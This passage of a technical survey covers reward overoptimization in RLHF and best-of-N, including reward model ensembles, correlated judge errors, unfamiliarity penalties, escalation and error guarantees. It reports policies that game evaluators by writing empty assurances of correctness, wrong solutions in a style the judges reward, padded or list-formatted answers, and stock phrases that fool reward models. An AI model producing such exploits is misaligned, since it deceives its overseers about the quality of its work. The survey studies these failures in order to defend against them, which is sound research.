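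The remaining $0.32\sigma^2$ appears as disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that the error in the average and the disagreement between evaluators are separate components, so the size of one doesn't indicate the size of the other on a given answer. A penalty on disagreement can't detect an error that all the evaluators make equally.

Analysis of the scores alone provably cannot detect an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give flowery answers an extra point, their scores are exactly what they would be if flowery answers really were one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an exact check or human ratings. That evidence has to be reliable, because noise in it affects every judge's apparent error at once and makes the judges look more correlated than they are.

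For best-of-N, Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how far the winning answer's score overstates its quality. If the errors have no heavier tails than a bell curve, and the evaluators have no constant offset, the average overstatement is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln N}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the average error when the errors follow a bell curve. One evaluator choosing among 16 answers has a limit of $2.35\sigma$. The five correlated evaluators reach the same limit at 59 answers, and five independent ones would reach it only at about a million. An exploit that a policy has learned to write doesn't have to follow a bell curve, so these figures illustrate the cost of correlation and don't predict when a real panel would fail.

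*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has a similar result for optimized policies. When a policy is aligned to an ensemble of $k$ unbiased reward models, the gap between its gold score and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. If the reward models share a bias, adding more of them leads to the policy that scores best on the biased average.

### Reward model ensembles in 2023

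Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five small reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold score and labeled the training pairs. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They compared optimizing the mean of the five scores, the minimum (worst-case optimization), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization).

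In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules produced final gold scores up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's, or up to 75% higher with the noisy labels. The gold score never fell with the minimum or the penalized mean, but it did fall with the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to defend against. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original policy. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the improvement. Training on the mean also moved the policy toward answers on which the five models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold, compared with about 20% under the penalized mean.

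The members of these ensembles differed only in their last stage of training, and their labels came from another model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether it helps if the members also differ in pretraining, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times with different fine-tuning seeds. They could then compare five reward models with separate pretraining to five that shared it.

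| Scoring the candidate summaries | Win rate over the original policy |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The table shows results for best-of-N with 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean rule. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models also did best in reinforcement learning, where their gold score fell only with the smallest reward models.

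That gold score came from a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a model that had not seen the data, it revealed more exploitation. They then looked at what the policies wrote and found several habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

- A policy trained to be helpful put about half its answers in list form, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
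- A policy trained to summarize doubled the length of its summaries and copied longer passages from the source.
- A policy trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

Two reward models with separate pretraining picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. But on answers far from their training data, all five models could make the same mistake, such as rewarding length too much. Taking the minimum score can't correct this, because the lowest of the five scores is also too high.

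### Correlated errors across model families

Judges from different companies may still share flaws. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

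Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading every judge on a panel could therefore make the panel more accurate but less diverse. They also found that using one model's answers as the key for grading others inflated the scores of weaker models, because the mistakes they shared with that model were counted as correct. A panel can likewise give a high score to a wrong answer if most of its judges would have made the same mistake.

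*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect majority voting. Nine judges from seven model families classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators determined the correct label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by the variance formula makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

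| Test set | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |

Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote of independent judges. Some of the correlation between judges may come from ambiguous items, on which the human majority is a poor guide. But the same calculation for human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the correlation.

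Comparing panels with the best judge is a little unfair, because a developer without correct labels can't know which judge is best, and a panel protects against choosing a bad one. But the average correlation between judges' errors on ordinary items may make a panel look safer against an optimizer than it is. A policy can exploit a single kind of bad answer that most of the panel overrates, even if the judges' errors are otherwise unrelated.

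### Panels with some corrupted scores

Another problem is that individual judges occasionally return nonsense. In *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), some judges' replies didn't follow the required format, and the scoring program recorded them as zeros. This happened in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge's rate was 33%.

The RoPoLL method combines ratings using the geometric median instead of the mean, which a single extreme score can distort. The researchers collected ratings from 13 open models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters and formed panels of three. They then replaced up to half of the individual ratings with bad ones and measured how far the combined ratings were from reference ratings.

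How much the geometric median improved on the mean depended on the kind of corruption. When 30% of the ratings had each quality set at random to the lowest or highest grade, one panel's typical error was 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. When the bad ratings were far outside the scale, the error in one test reached 4,951 points with the mean, compared with 9.2 with the geometric median. A simple check that each rating lies on the scale would also stop such ratings. The two methods differed little when ratings were set to zero or inverted. Without corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% larger than the mean's.

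With three judges and 30% corruption, about 22% of answers get at least two bad ratings, and neither the ordinary nor the geometric median offers any guarantee for those answers. The ordinary median did as well as the geometric median except when the bad ratings mixed the lowest and highest grades. The experiment therefore supports using the ordinary median against sporadic failures when a panel returns one number per answer.

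The researchers corrupted each rating at random, so one judge's failure didn't make another's more likely, and nobody chose answers to cause the failures. By contrast, a policy trained to exploit the panel's score gains most from answers that mislead several judges together. If most of the panel is misled, the median score is wrong too. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between their judges' scores and estimated that a panel of three was worth about 1.5 independent judges.

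### Policies trained against the whole panel

In the closest 2026 experiment to a direct test, a panel did not prevent exploitation. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on grade-school math. The reward was the logarithm of the probability an evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" When the policy graded itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but it collapsed with longer training while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to write empty assurances that the answer was right.

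The researchers then averaged this reward over four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again improved at first and then collapsed late in training. The policy had learned to write wrong solutions in a style that most of the evaluators rewarded.

Averaging logarithms is stricter than averaging probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 29%. One doubtful evaluator could therefore lower the reward considerably, yet the policy still found exploits that received high rewards. This makes it less likely that using the minimum score would have prevented the collapse, though Rentschler and Roberts did not test it. One of the four evaluators also changed during training,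 so the panel wasn't fully frozen.

Supplying correct answers from outside the panel worked better than adding evaluators. When the evaluation prompt included the correct answer for 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly, and with 10% it stayed stable. This agrees with Afrin and Shihab's proof that only evidence from outside the panel can reveal an error the evaluators share.

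A second experiment suggests that disagreement can still be useful in training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same base model with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, using two judges. Their method, RaRE, handles disagreement in three steps:

1. Each judge grades the answer, and the program calculates the gap between the two grades as a share of the scale.
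2. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the program replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the group's other answers, leaving out any with equally large disagreements.
3. The replaced answer then has an advantage of zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it.

RaRE's treatment of an exploit that fools one judge is milder than taking the minimum score, which would push the policy away from the exploit. It also gives more weight to a judge whose probabilities are concentrated on one grade than to one that spreads them over several.

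On HealthBench, training on the plain average of the Gemini and DeepSeek judges gave a score of 30.7%, while training on each judge alone gave 29.6% and 33.8%. Dropping the 5% or so of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 34.7%. The full method, with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, reached 36.4%, compared with 33.9% for the best single judge. On science questions, the full method's advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

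The benefit of dropping answers is less certain than these figures suggest. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, dropping answers without the confidence weights gave 29.5%, well below either judge alone. In a test of thresholds on a smaller set of questions, the score was 31.4% with no answers dropped, 27.3% with 2% dropped and 33.0% with 5% dropped. Differences between training runs could explain this erratic pattern. GPT-4o-mini also graded the medical results, but the full method still ranked first when an independent judge graded them.

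The experiment measured final quality, not the gap between the panel's score and a gold score during training. It therefore can't show whether the policies were exploiting errors that both judges shared. Such errors would have produced no disagreement between the judges to act on.

Afrin and Shihab tested five evaluators for selecting answers instead of training a model, using math problems with exact answers. For each problem, the evaluators scored 32 attempts by a very small model. Selecting by the mean score found a correct attempt for about 10% of problems, and using the minimum score or a penalty for disagreement found one for about 11%. The single evaluator that had done best on separate problems found one for 7.5%. About 37% of the problems had a correct attempt available, so every combining rule failed on most of the problems it could have gotten right. With 120 test problems, the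 differences between the combining rules were too small to distinguish from chance.

No published experiment appears to have compared the mean, minimum, median and penalized mean by training policies against the same fully frozen panel of different model families, with an exact gold score and enough steps to see which exploit takes over. It is therefore unclear how much longer a policy takes to find an exploit shared by the evaluators under the stricter rules.

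### Cost per scored answer

A panel of five needs five evaluator calls for each answer, but most of the benefit comes from the first few evaluators. If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.6, going from one evaluator to three reduces the error variance by 27%, and going from three to five removes only another 5% of the original variance. Coste and colleagues likewise found little difference between ensembles of four and five.

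The cost of running a panel also depends on the size of its members. One RoPoLL panel had 38 billion parameters in total, about an eighteenth as many as the largest single judge. When 30% of the ratings in both sets were corrupted, the panel's ratings were more accurate than that judge's. Part of this advantage comes from the test itself, because a single judge has no other members to outvote a corrupted rating.

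*UMM-RM* (2025) describes three ways to build ensembles of reward models that need less computation. Several small scoring layers can share one large network, each ensemble member can be a small set of extra weights, or the developer can average the weights of several models into one that needs only a single call. All three require access to the weights and some additional training before the developer freezes the evaluator. The members also share most of their network or start from the same pretrained model, and this kind of similarity made ensembles less effective in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

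A training program that uses the mean of the evaluators' scores can make fewer calls by drawing one evaluator at random for each group of answers. As with smoothing, fewer calls mean noisier scores.

In best-of-N, one evaluator can score all the candidates, and the rest of the panel can then score only a shortlist of those it ranked highest. With 100 candidates and a shortlist of ten, a panel of five needs 140 calls instead of 500. But if ten candidates exploit the first evaluator, they can fill the shortlist, and the other four evaluators will have no good answer to score.

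## Penalizing or rejecting unfamiliar answers

Disagreement among several evaluators is a reason to distrust an answer's score. With only one reward model, a program can instead check whether the answer is unlike those the model was trained on. Researchers call such answers out-of-distribution.

Training constrains a reward model's scores only on the answers in its preference data. On other answers the model extrapolates, and training doesn't correct its errors. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, paired answers that policies wrote during reinforcement learning with the starting policy's answers to the same prompts. If an answer contained only tokens that were plausible given the reward model's training data, the reward model and the gold model agreed on the better answer in 75.9% of pairs. For other answers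 they agreed in 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Picking the highest-scoring answer from a large batch favors answers with these unreliable scores. Suppose all answers to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points for 99% of them and 3 points for the unusual 1%. A batch of ten answers usually contains no unusual ones. A batch of 1,000 contains about ten, and the largest overestimate among them averages about 4.6 points, compared with 1.6 among the ordinary answers, so the top-scoring answer will nearly always be an unusual one.

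### Penalty, refusal and escalation

Once a program has some measure of how unfamiliar an answer is, it can use that measure in three ways.

- Subtract a penalty from the score that grows with unfamiliarity. This is a form of pessimism.
- Refuse to score any answer above a threshold.
- Pass such answers to a stronger evaluator or a person.

Suppose an ordinary answer scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.3, and a strange one scores 3.5 with an uncertainty of 2.0. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 1.7 and 1.5, so the ordinary answer wins. But if the strange answer scored 10 with the same uncertainty, it would win despite the penalty. Rejecting strange answers outright prevents this however high they score, though it also excludes the ones that deserved their scores.

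The right size for the penalty depends on what the uncertainty means. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward for an answer as a probability distribution instead of a single number. If the distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the cautious reward they derive is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

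where $\beta$ is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a standard deviation of 0.5 costs 1.25 points and a standard deviation of 1 costs 5. The formula helps only if $\sigma$ reflects how wrong the reward model is likely to be, and an ordinary reward model outputs no $\sigma$ at all. Estimating the variance from an ensemble of five gives a typical error of about 71%.

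Disagreement within an ensemble can also be meaningless. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that two reward models can give the same answer very different scores while agreeing on every comparison, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

### The caution method

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity with one frozen reward model and one small extra network. They borrow the idea from game-playing agents that earn a bonus for situations they can't predict, which encourages them to explore, and turn the bonus into a penalty. The method, called caution, has five steps:

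1. The program takes the internal features that the frozen reward model computes for an answer, in this case the output of its first ten layers.
2. The policy writes answers to ordinary questions. The experiments used up to 5,000 examples from the training part of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Nobody has to label them.
3. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's features for these answers.
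4. At selection time, the program measures the predictor's squared error on each candidate. The error tends to be small for answers like those in step 2 and larger for others.
5. The program rescales rewards and errors to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward, and keeps the candidate with the highest result.

If $\hat r$ is the reward, $P$ the predictor's output and $T$ the reward model's features, the penalized score is

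$$\hat r_{\text{pess}}(x, y) = \hat r(x, y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x, y) - T(x, y)\rVert^2$$

In the experiments, $\lambda = 0$ means the reward alone and $\lambda = 1$ the penalty alone, so the reward effectively has a weight of $1-\lambda$. The paper lists both 0.8 and 0.2 as its main setting, but only 0.8 fits the main results. At 0.8, unfamiliarity counts four times as much as reward. A candidate with a reward 2 standard deviations above average and an error 1 standard deviation above average scores 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. It loses to a candidate with an average reward and an error half a standard deviation below average, which scores 0.4.

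Yu and colleagues tested the method by selecting among up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K answers, so the competition problems in MATH-500 and the mostly non-mathematical tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were new to it. The table shows the share of correct selections at N = 512, with the best result at any N in parentheses.

| Test questions | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
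|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 80.3% (81.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 22.1% (22.9%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

On GSM8K, caution prevents most of the decline that large N otherwise causes. The last row shows that adding the reward model's score to the penalty halved accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, from 22.1% to 11.0%, so under heavy selection the score was worse than no information. The penalty alone did better even though it doesn't assess whether an answer is right and only favors the candidate most like the policy's usual answers to grade-school math. The rise from 1.7% to 11.0% therefore comes from diluting a harmful score, and a developer who knew this would have stopped using the reward model for these tasks. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward model to the penalty improved accuracy by less than one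 percentage point.

The penalty may partly be detecting formatting. The prompt asked for the final number on a marked line at the end. For one question, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without that line first among 1,000 answers, and caution moved it down to 996th place. For another, caution moved a short, correct answer with the line from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems many answers contain the right number in the wrong format, and that the penalty filters these out. A simple rule that checks for that line could do the same, and comparing caution with such a rule would show how much the predictor adds.

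Training the predictor to reproduce the output of a randomly initialized network worked less well than training it to reproduce the reward model's features. Accuracy at N = 512 was at most 74.9% with the random network, compared with 81.0% for caution at the same $\lambda$. The random network still reduced the decline, since the reward alone scored 71.2% in this test, but its best result at any N never exceeded the reward model's best. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the error of the simplified ones on typical answers, but they led to slightly worse selections, probably because they also reproduced the features of unusual answers.

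### What the theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting. They represent each answer as a list of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and split the possible directions into a familiar part and an unfamiliar part. The proof requires the following:

- True quality is a linear function of the familiar part alone.
- The reward model is also linear and is exactly right about the familiar part. All its errors come from the unfamiliar part.
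- The predictor learns only from answers that lie entirely in the familiar part, and it is large enough for its error to track an answer's distance from that part.
- The penalty is strong enough to outweigh the reward model's error in any unfamiliar direction.

Let $s$ be the spread of the reward model's errors divided by the spread of true quality. Ordinary best-of-N then achieves $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ of the quality of the best available answer, however large N is. If the two spreads are equal, this is 71%. With caution, the expected shortfall stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N, while the quality of the best available answer keeps growing with N, so the fraction achieved approaches 100%.

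These assumptions leave out some of the hardest cases. True quality doesn't depend on the unfamiliar part, so no answer can be better for being new, and the penalty never does harm by ruling out originality. Ordinary best-of-N also keeps improving with N in this model, only more slowly than it could, so the theorem doesn't describe the collapse seen in the experiments. And the proof covers predictors that imitate a random network, the version that did poorly in practice.

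### What counts as familiar

The theorem assumes that the predictor learns from answers the reward model scores correctly, but in practice it learns from whatever the policy writes, including exploits. If 4% of the policy's answers contain a stock phrase that fools the reward model, about 200 of 5,000 training examples will contain it, and the predictor can learn to treat it as normal. According to Lyu and colleagues' exposure calculation, such common exploits are among the most likely to become dominant during training. Caution is better suited to exploits that are rare in the policy's ordinary answers and appear only in a large search.

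Comparing new answers with the reward model's own training data avoids this problem. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do so without retraining the reward model. They use the list of features $e$ that its last layer multiplies by weights to get the score, and calculate

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

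The sum runs over all answers in the preference data, $b$ sets the overall scale, and the small term $\lambda I$ ensures that $M$ has an inverse. Suppose there are only two features, and $M$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere because the training answers varied mostly along the first feature. With $b = 1$, an answer with features (2, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one with features (0, 2) has an uncertainty of 2. The program calculates the inverse of $M$ only once, so each new answer takes little computation. But it needs the original preference data, which the publisher of a reward model may not have released.

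In tests with a larger gold model, this uncertainty rose during training as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. On a summarization task, it tracked that gap better than the disagreement among three smaller reward models did. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar distance, which measures how far an answer's features lie from those of the policy's ordinary answers before reinforcement learning.

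Dai and colleagues look at individual tokens instead. They keep the part of the reward model that predicts the next token, which developers normally remove, and train it on the answers in the preference data. If the predicted probability of any token in a new answer falls below a tiny threshold, the answer counts as unsupported. This makes the test more sensitive to a single unlikely token than a perplexity filter, which averages over many. Even if only one token in a thousand fell below the threshold by chance, 39% of 500-token answers would count as unsupported. The method also requires training the reward model with the extra output, so it suits developers who build their own evaluator and then freeze it, but can't be added to a finished evaluator.

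### Training against the penalty

Caution has faced only best-of-N selection. Both Zhang and colleagues and Dai and colleagues went further and trained policies under their penalties, using PPO.

Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes. During training, PPO estimates how much reward a partly written answer will eventually earn. Their method sets this estimate to a minimum after any unsupported token and leaves other estimates unchanged. The gold score kept rising with all three proxies, while most of the five comparison methods, which included ensembles and a penalty for drifting from the original policy, showed overoptimization. Unsupported tokens stayed rare under the new method but became much more common as the conventional runs overoptimized. They prove that training converges to the policy that scores highest on the proxy using only supported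 tokens, so the policy can still learn an exploit written in ordinary words.

Zhang and colleagues first subtracted each answer's uncertainty from its reward. GPT-4 and human raters preferred the resulting policy to one trained without the penalty by 33.5% to 27.0% on dialogue and by 50% to 30% on summaries, with the rest ties. Their main method, AdvPO, is less pessimistic because it penalizes the policy's average shift away from a set of reference answers, rather than each unusual answer separately. AdvPO beat the per-answer penalty by 36.0% to 24.5% on dialogue and by 67% to 30% on summaries. Much of the gain on summaries probably came from the good reference answers, since AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%.

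These experiments, together with the best-of-N results, give uneven evidence on three ways the approach can fail.

Many wrong answers look familiar. When the penalty alone was used to choose among 512 answers to each GSM8K question, about 20% of the chosen answers still failed the check. In the data from Dai and colleagues, the reward model misjudged about a quarter of the pairs in which every token was supported.

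These methods can also make the opposite error and penalize an answer that is new and better. None of these studies reports how often this happened. AdvPO's advantage over the per-answer penalty suggests that too much pessimism makes results worse, but the reference answers make that comparison hard to interpret. A direct test would collect correct answers that use an unusual method and count how many lose first place because of the penalty.

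An optimizer can also learn to produce bad answers that look familiar. The two PPO experiments had encouraging results within the length of their runs, but neither tested whether the final policies had learned exploits made of familiar text. Best-of-N gives some indication, because selecting on the penalized score favors answers with a high reward and a low penalty from the predictor. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy under caution fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0% at N = 512, so larger searches were still finding bad answers with high penalized scores. No experiment appears to have trained a policy on caution's penalized score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates across reward models, omits policy training to keep its comparisons clean, so a good result there wouldn't show whether a policy would learn such exploits.

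GRPO would weaken any of these penalties because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. A penalty can discourage only answers that are less familiar than others in their group, so it has no effect once the whole group shares an exploit.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Escalation replaces a doubtful score with a better one, so an unusual answer can still win. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, treats the ability to ask for guidance when needed as a key property of any judge weaker than the system it oversees. It also notes that general-purpose language models report their own uncertainty unreliably.

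Xu and colleagues built such a system by combining an 8-billion-parameter model, which compares two answers, with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The small model has a special last layer that estimates how far a pair of answers lies from its training data, so this method also requires preparing the evaluator before freezing it. Pairs whose estimated distance exceeds a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1. The estimate is designed to exclude pairs that are uncertain only because people's preferences differ, since a stronger judge can't resolve those. The next table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, where the worse answer often has the more appealing style.

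| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the uncertain pairs to the stronger judge is clearly better than sending random pairs, but most of the gain comes from using the stronger judge at all. With 10.7% of pairs sent, random choice recovers more than half of the improvement. The uncertain pairs also took longer to judge.

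The effect was smaller in reinforcement learning. A policy trained on the small model alone won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard. Sending 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar number at random gave 28.5%. The researchers measured final quality but didn't track a gold score during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether escalation delayed exploitation. Training would favor exploits that the small model scores highly and with confidence, and these would never reach the stronger judge.

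### Error guarantees and why selection breaks them

Some selective judges come with a statistical guarantee. They give a verdict only when they are confident enough, and the guarantee limits the share of those verdicts that are wrong. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, describe a version for pairwise comparisons that leaves the judge's weights unchanged:

1. The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and the program averages the probabilities it gives to the first answer. A judge that gives 95% to whichever answer comes first ends up at 50%, which counts as complete uncertainty.
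2. The program does this for a set of comparisons that people have already labeled.
3. It finds the loosest confidence threshold at which the number of wrong verdicts is at least one below the target share. With a 10% target and 300 accepted verdicts, at most 29 may be wrong.
4. On new comparisons, it accepts verdicts that pass the threshold and withholds the rest.

In tests with a 10% limit on errors among accepted verdicts, 9.7% to 9.9% of those verdicts were wrong. The method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler approaches under the same limit.

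Other methods make use of the withheld cases. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) passes them to stronger judges in turn, which cost 40% less than using GPT-4 for everything. The cases that remained undecided were harder to settle, since people disagreed more about them too. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tries a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, and keeps its error guarantee across both modes. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first narrows several answers to a shortlist that contains people's favorite with high probability, then picks one only if it can certify the choice.

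The guarantee in *SCOPE* assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new cases come from the same source as the labeled ones, so that shuffling them together would make no difference. Selecting answers for their scores violates this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover the selected answers. Suppose a judge marks single answers as right or wrong, and calibration on ordinary answers shows that at most 5% of its accepted verdicts are wrong. Suppose also that 1% of the policy's answers contain an exploit that the judge marks as right with full confidence and scores above everything else. These errors fit within the 5% limit. But 63% of batches of 100 answers contain at least one exploit, so best-of-100 returns an exploit with a confident verdict for 63% of prompts.

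A refusal threshold has the same weakness. A developer might set it so that the program refuses only 1% of ordinary answers, but still wouldn't know how many of the highest-scoring answers are exploits that pass.

For best-of-N, the developer can restore the condition by calibrating on winners. The program runs the full selection on a set of prompts, people label the answers it returns, and the developer sets the threshold from those labels. The guarantee then holds for new prompts from the same source, as long as the policy, the evaluator and N stay the same. If the program replaces a refused winner with the runner-up, the calibration has to include that step, because runners-up are a different population. In reinforcement learning, every update changes the policy, so a threshold calibrated at step 100 has no guarantee at step 200. The developer would need fresh labels throughout the run,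 and could also use them to check directly whether the gold score was falling.

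## Limiting how hard the score is optimized

A refusal threshold calibrated on the winners of best-of-16 may fail at best-of-512, because the larger search finds more of the evaluator's mistakes. A developer who runs the search can therefore defend the evaluator by searching less. Fewer of the selected answers then exploit the evaluator's flaws, although the flaws remain.

### How far best-of-N moves the policy

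The usual measure of search strength is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones. For best-of-N, it has a standard formula:

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The derivation assigns each possible answer a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1 according to its score. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any percentile, while the best of N has the density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ over best-of-N answers. The average of $\log u$ over those answers is $-1/N$, so the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This formula assumes that no two answers tie. With ties, the true divergence is smaller.

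For N = 512, the formula gives 6.24 − 1.00, or about 5.24 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Each doubling of N adds only about 0.7 nats. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves using the square root of the divergence, which is 2.3 here. Doubling that would take more than 3 billion answers, a built-in limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

The divergence is an average over all answers, so it is of little use for judging any single exploit. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses a more direct limit. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the policy. If 0.1% of the policy's answers contain an exploit, best-of-N can select one at most 1.6% of the time when N is 16, but up to 40% of the time when N is 512.

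### When more search makes answers worse

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, predict the effect of N from the average true quality of answers at each percentile of the proxy score. As N grows, the selected answers come from higher percentiles. If quality rises with percentile throughout, increasing N always helps. If quality rises at first but falls near the top, the selected answers get better and then worse as N grows. Their quality can also fall throughout, or fall first and rise later.

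Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles. Best-of-N then returns a good answer with probability $0.9^N - 0.5^N$, which is 40% for N = 1, peaks at 60% for N = 3, and falls to 35% for N = 10 and under 1% for N = 50. Beyond N = 3, the batch is increasingly likely to contain a bad answer from the top tenth, which outscores every good answer.

The quality of the winners can change direction more than once as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state as a theorem that it cannot, whatever the shape of the underlying curve. Suppose the top 1% of answers in the example are also good. The chance of a good answer is then 41% for N = 1, 63% for N = 3, 29% for N = 25 and 99% for N = 500, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

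### Choosing the stopping point

HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the N at which true quality peaks:

1. The program collects answers from the policy, each with a proxy score and a true score.
2. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. It estimates how the winners' expected true quality changes with N.
4. It finds the point at which that change is zero and rounds to a whole number.

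If $r_t(u)$ is the average true quality at percentile $u$, the condition in the last step is

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

Quality can change direction more than once as N increases, so this point may be a local minimum or the lower of two peaks. A developer can guard against both by calculating the estimated quality over the whole range of N, which needs no further data.

The same approach can tune two variants of best-of-N. Soft best-of-N picks among the N answers at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. A parameter λ sets how steeply they rise. At zero, every answer is equally likely, and at very high values the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many answers and keeps the highest-scoring. With μ = 0.5, for example, it generates 1.5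 answers on average, which ordinary best-of-N can't do because N must be a whole number.

Khalaf and colleagues show that when scores are percentiles, Best-of-Poisson's divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum needed for the same average proxy score. This makes it an efficient way to apply a chosen amount of optimization pressure, but it doesn't prevent exploitation. In their experiments, true quality eventually fell under Best-of-Poisson too.

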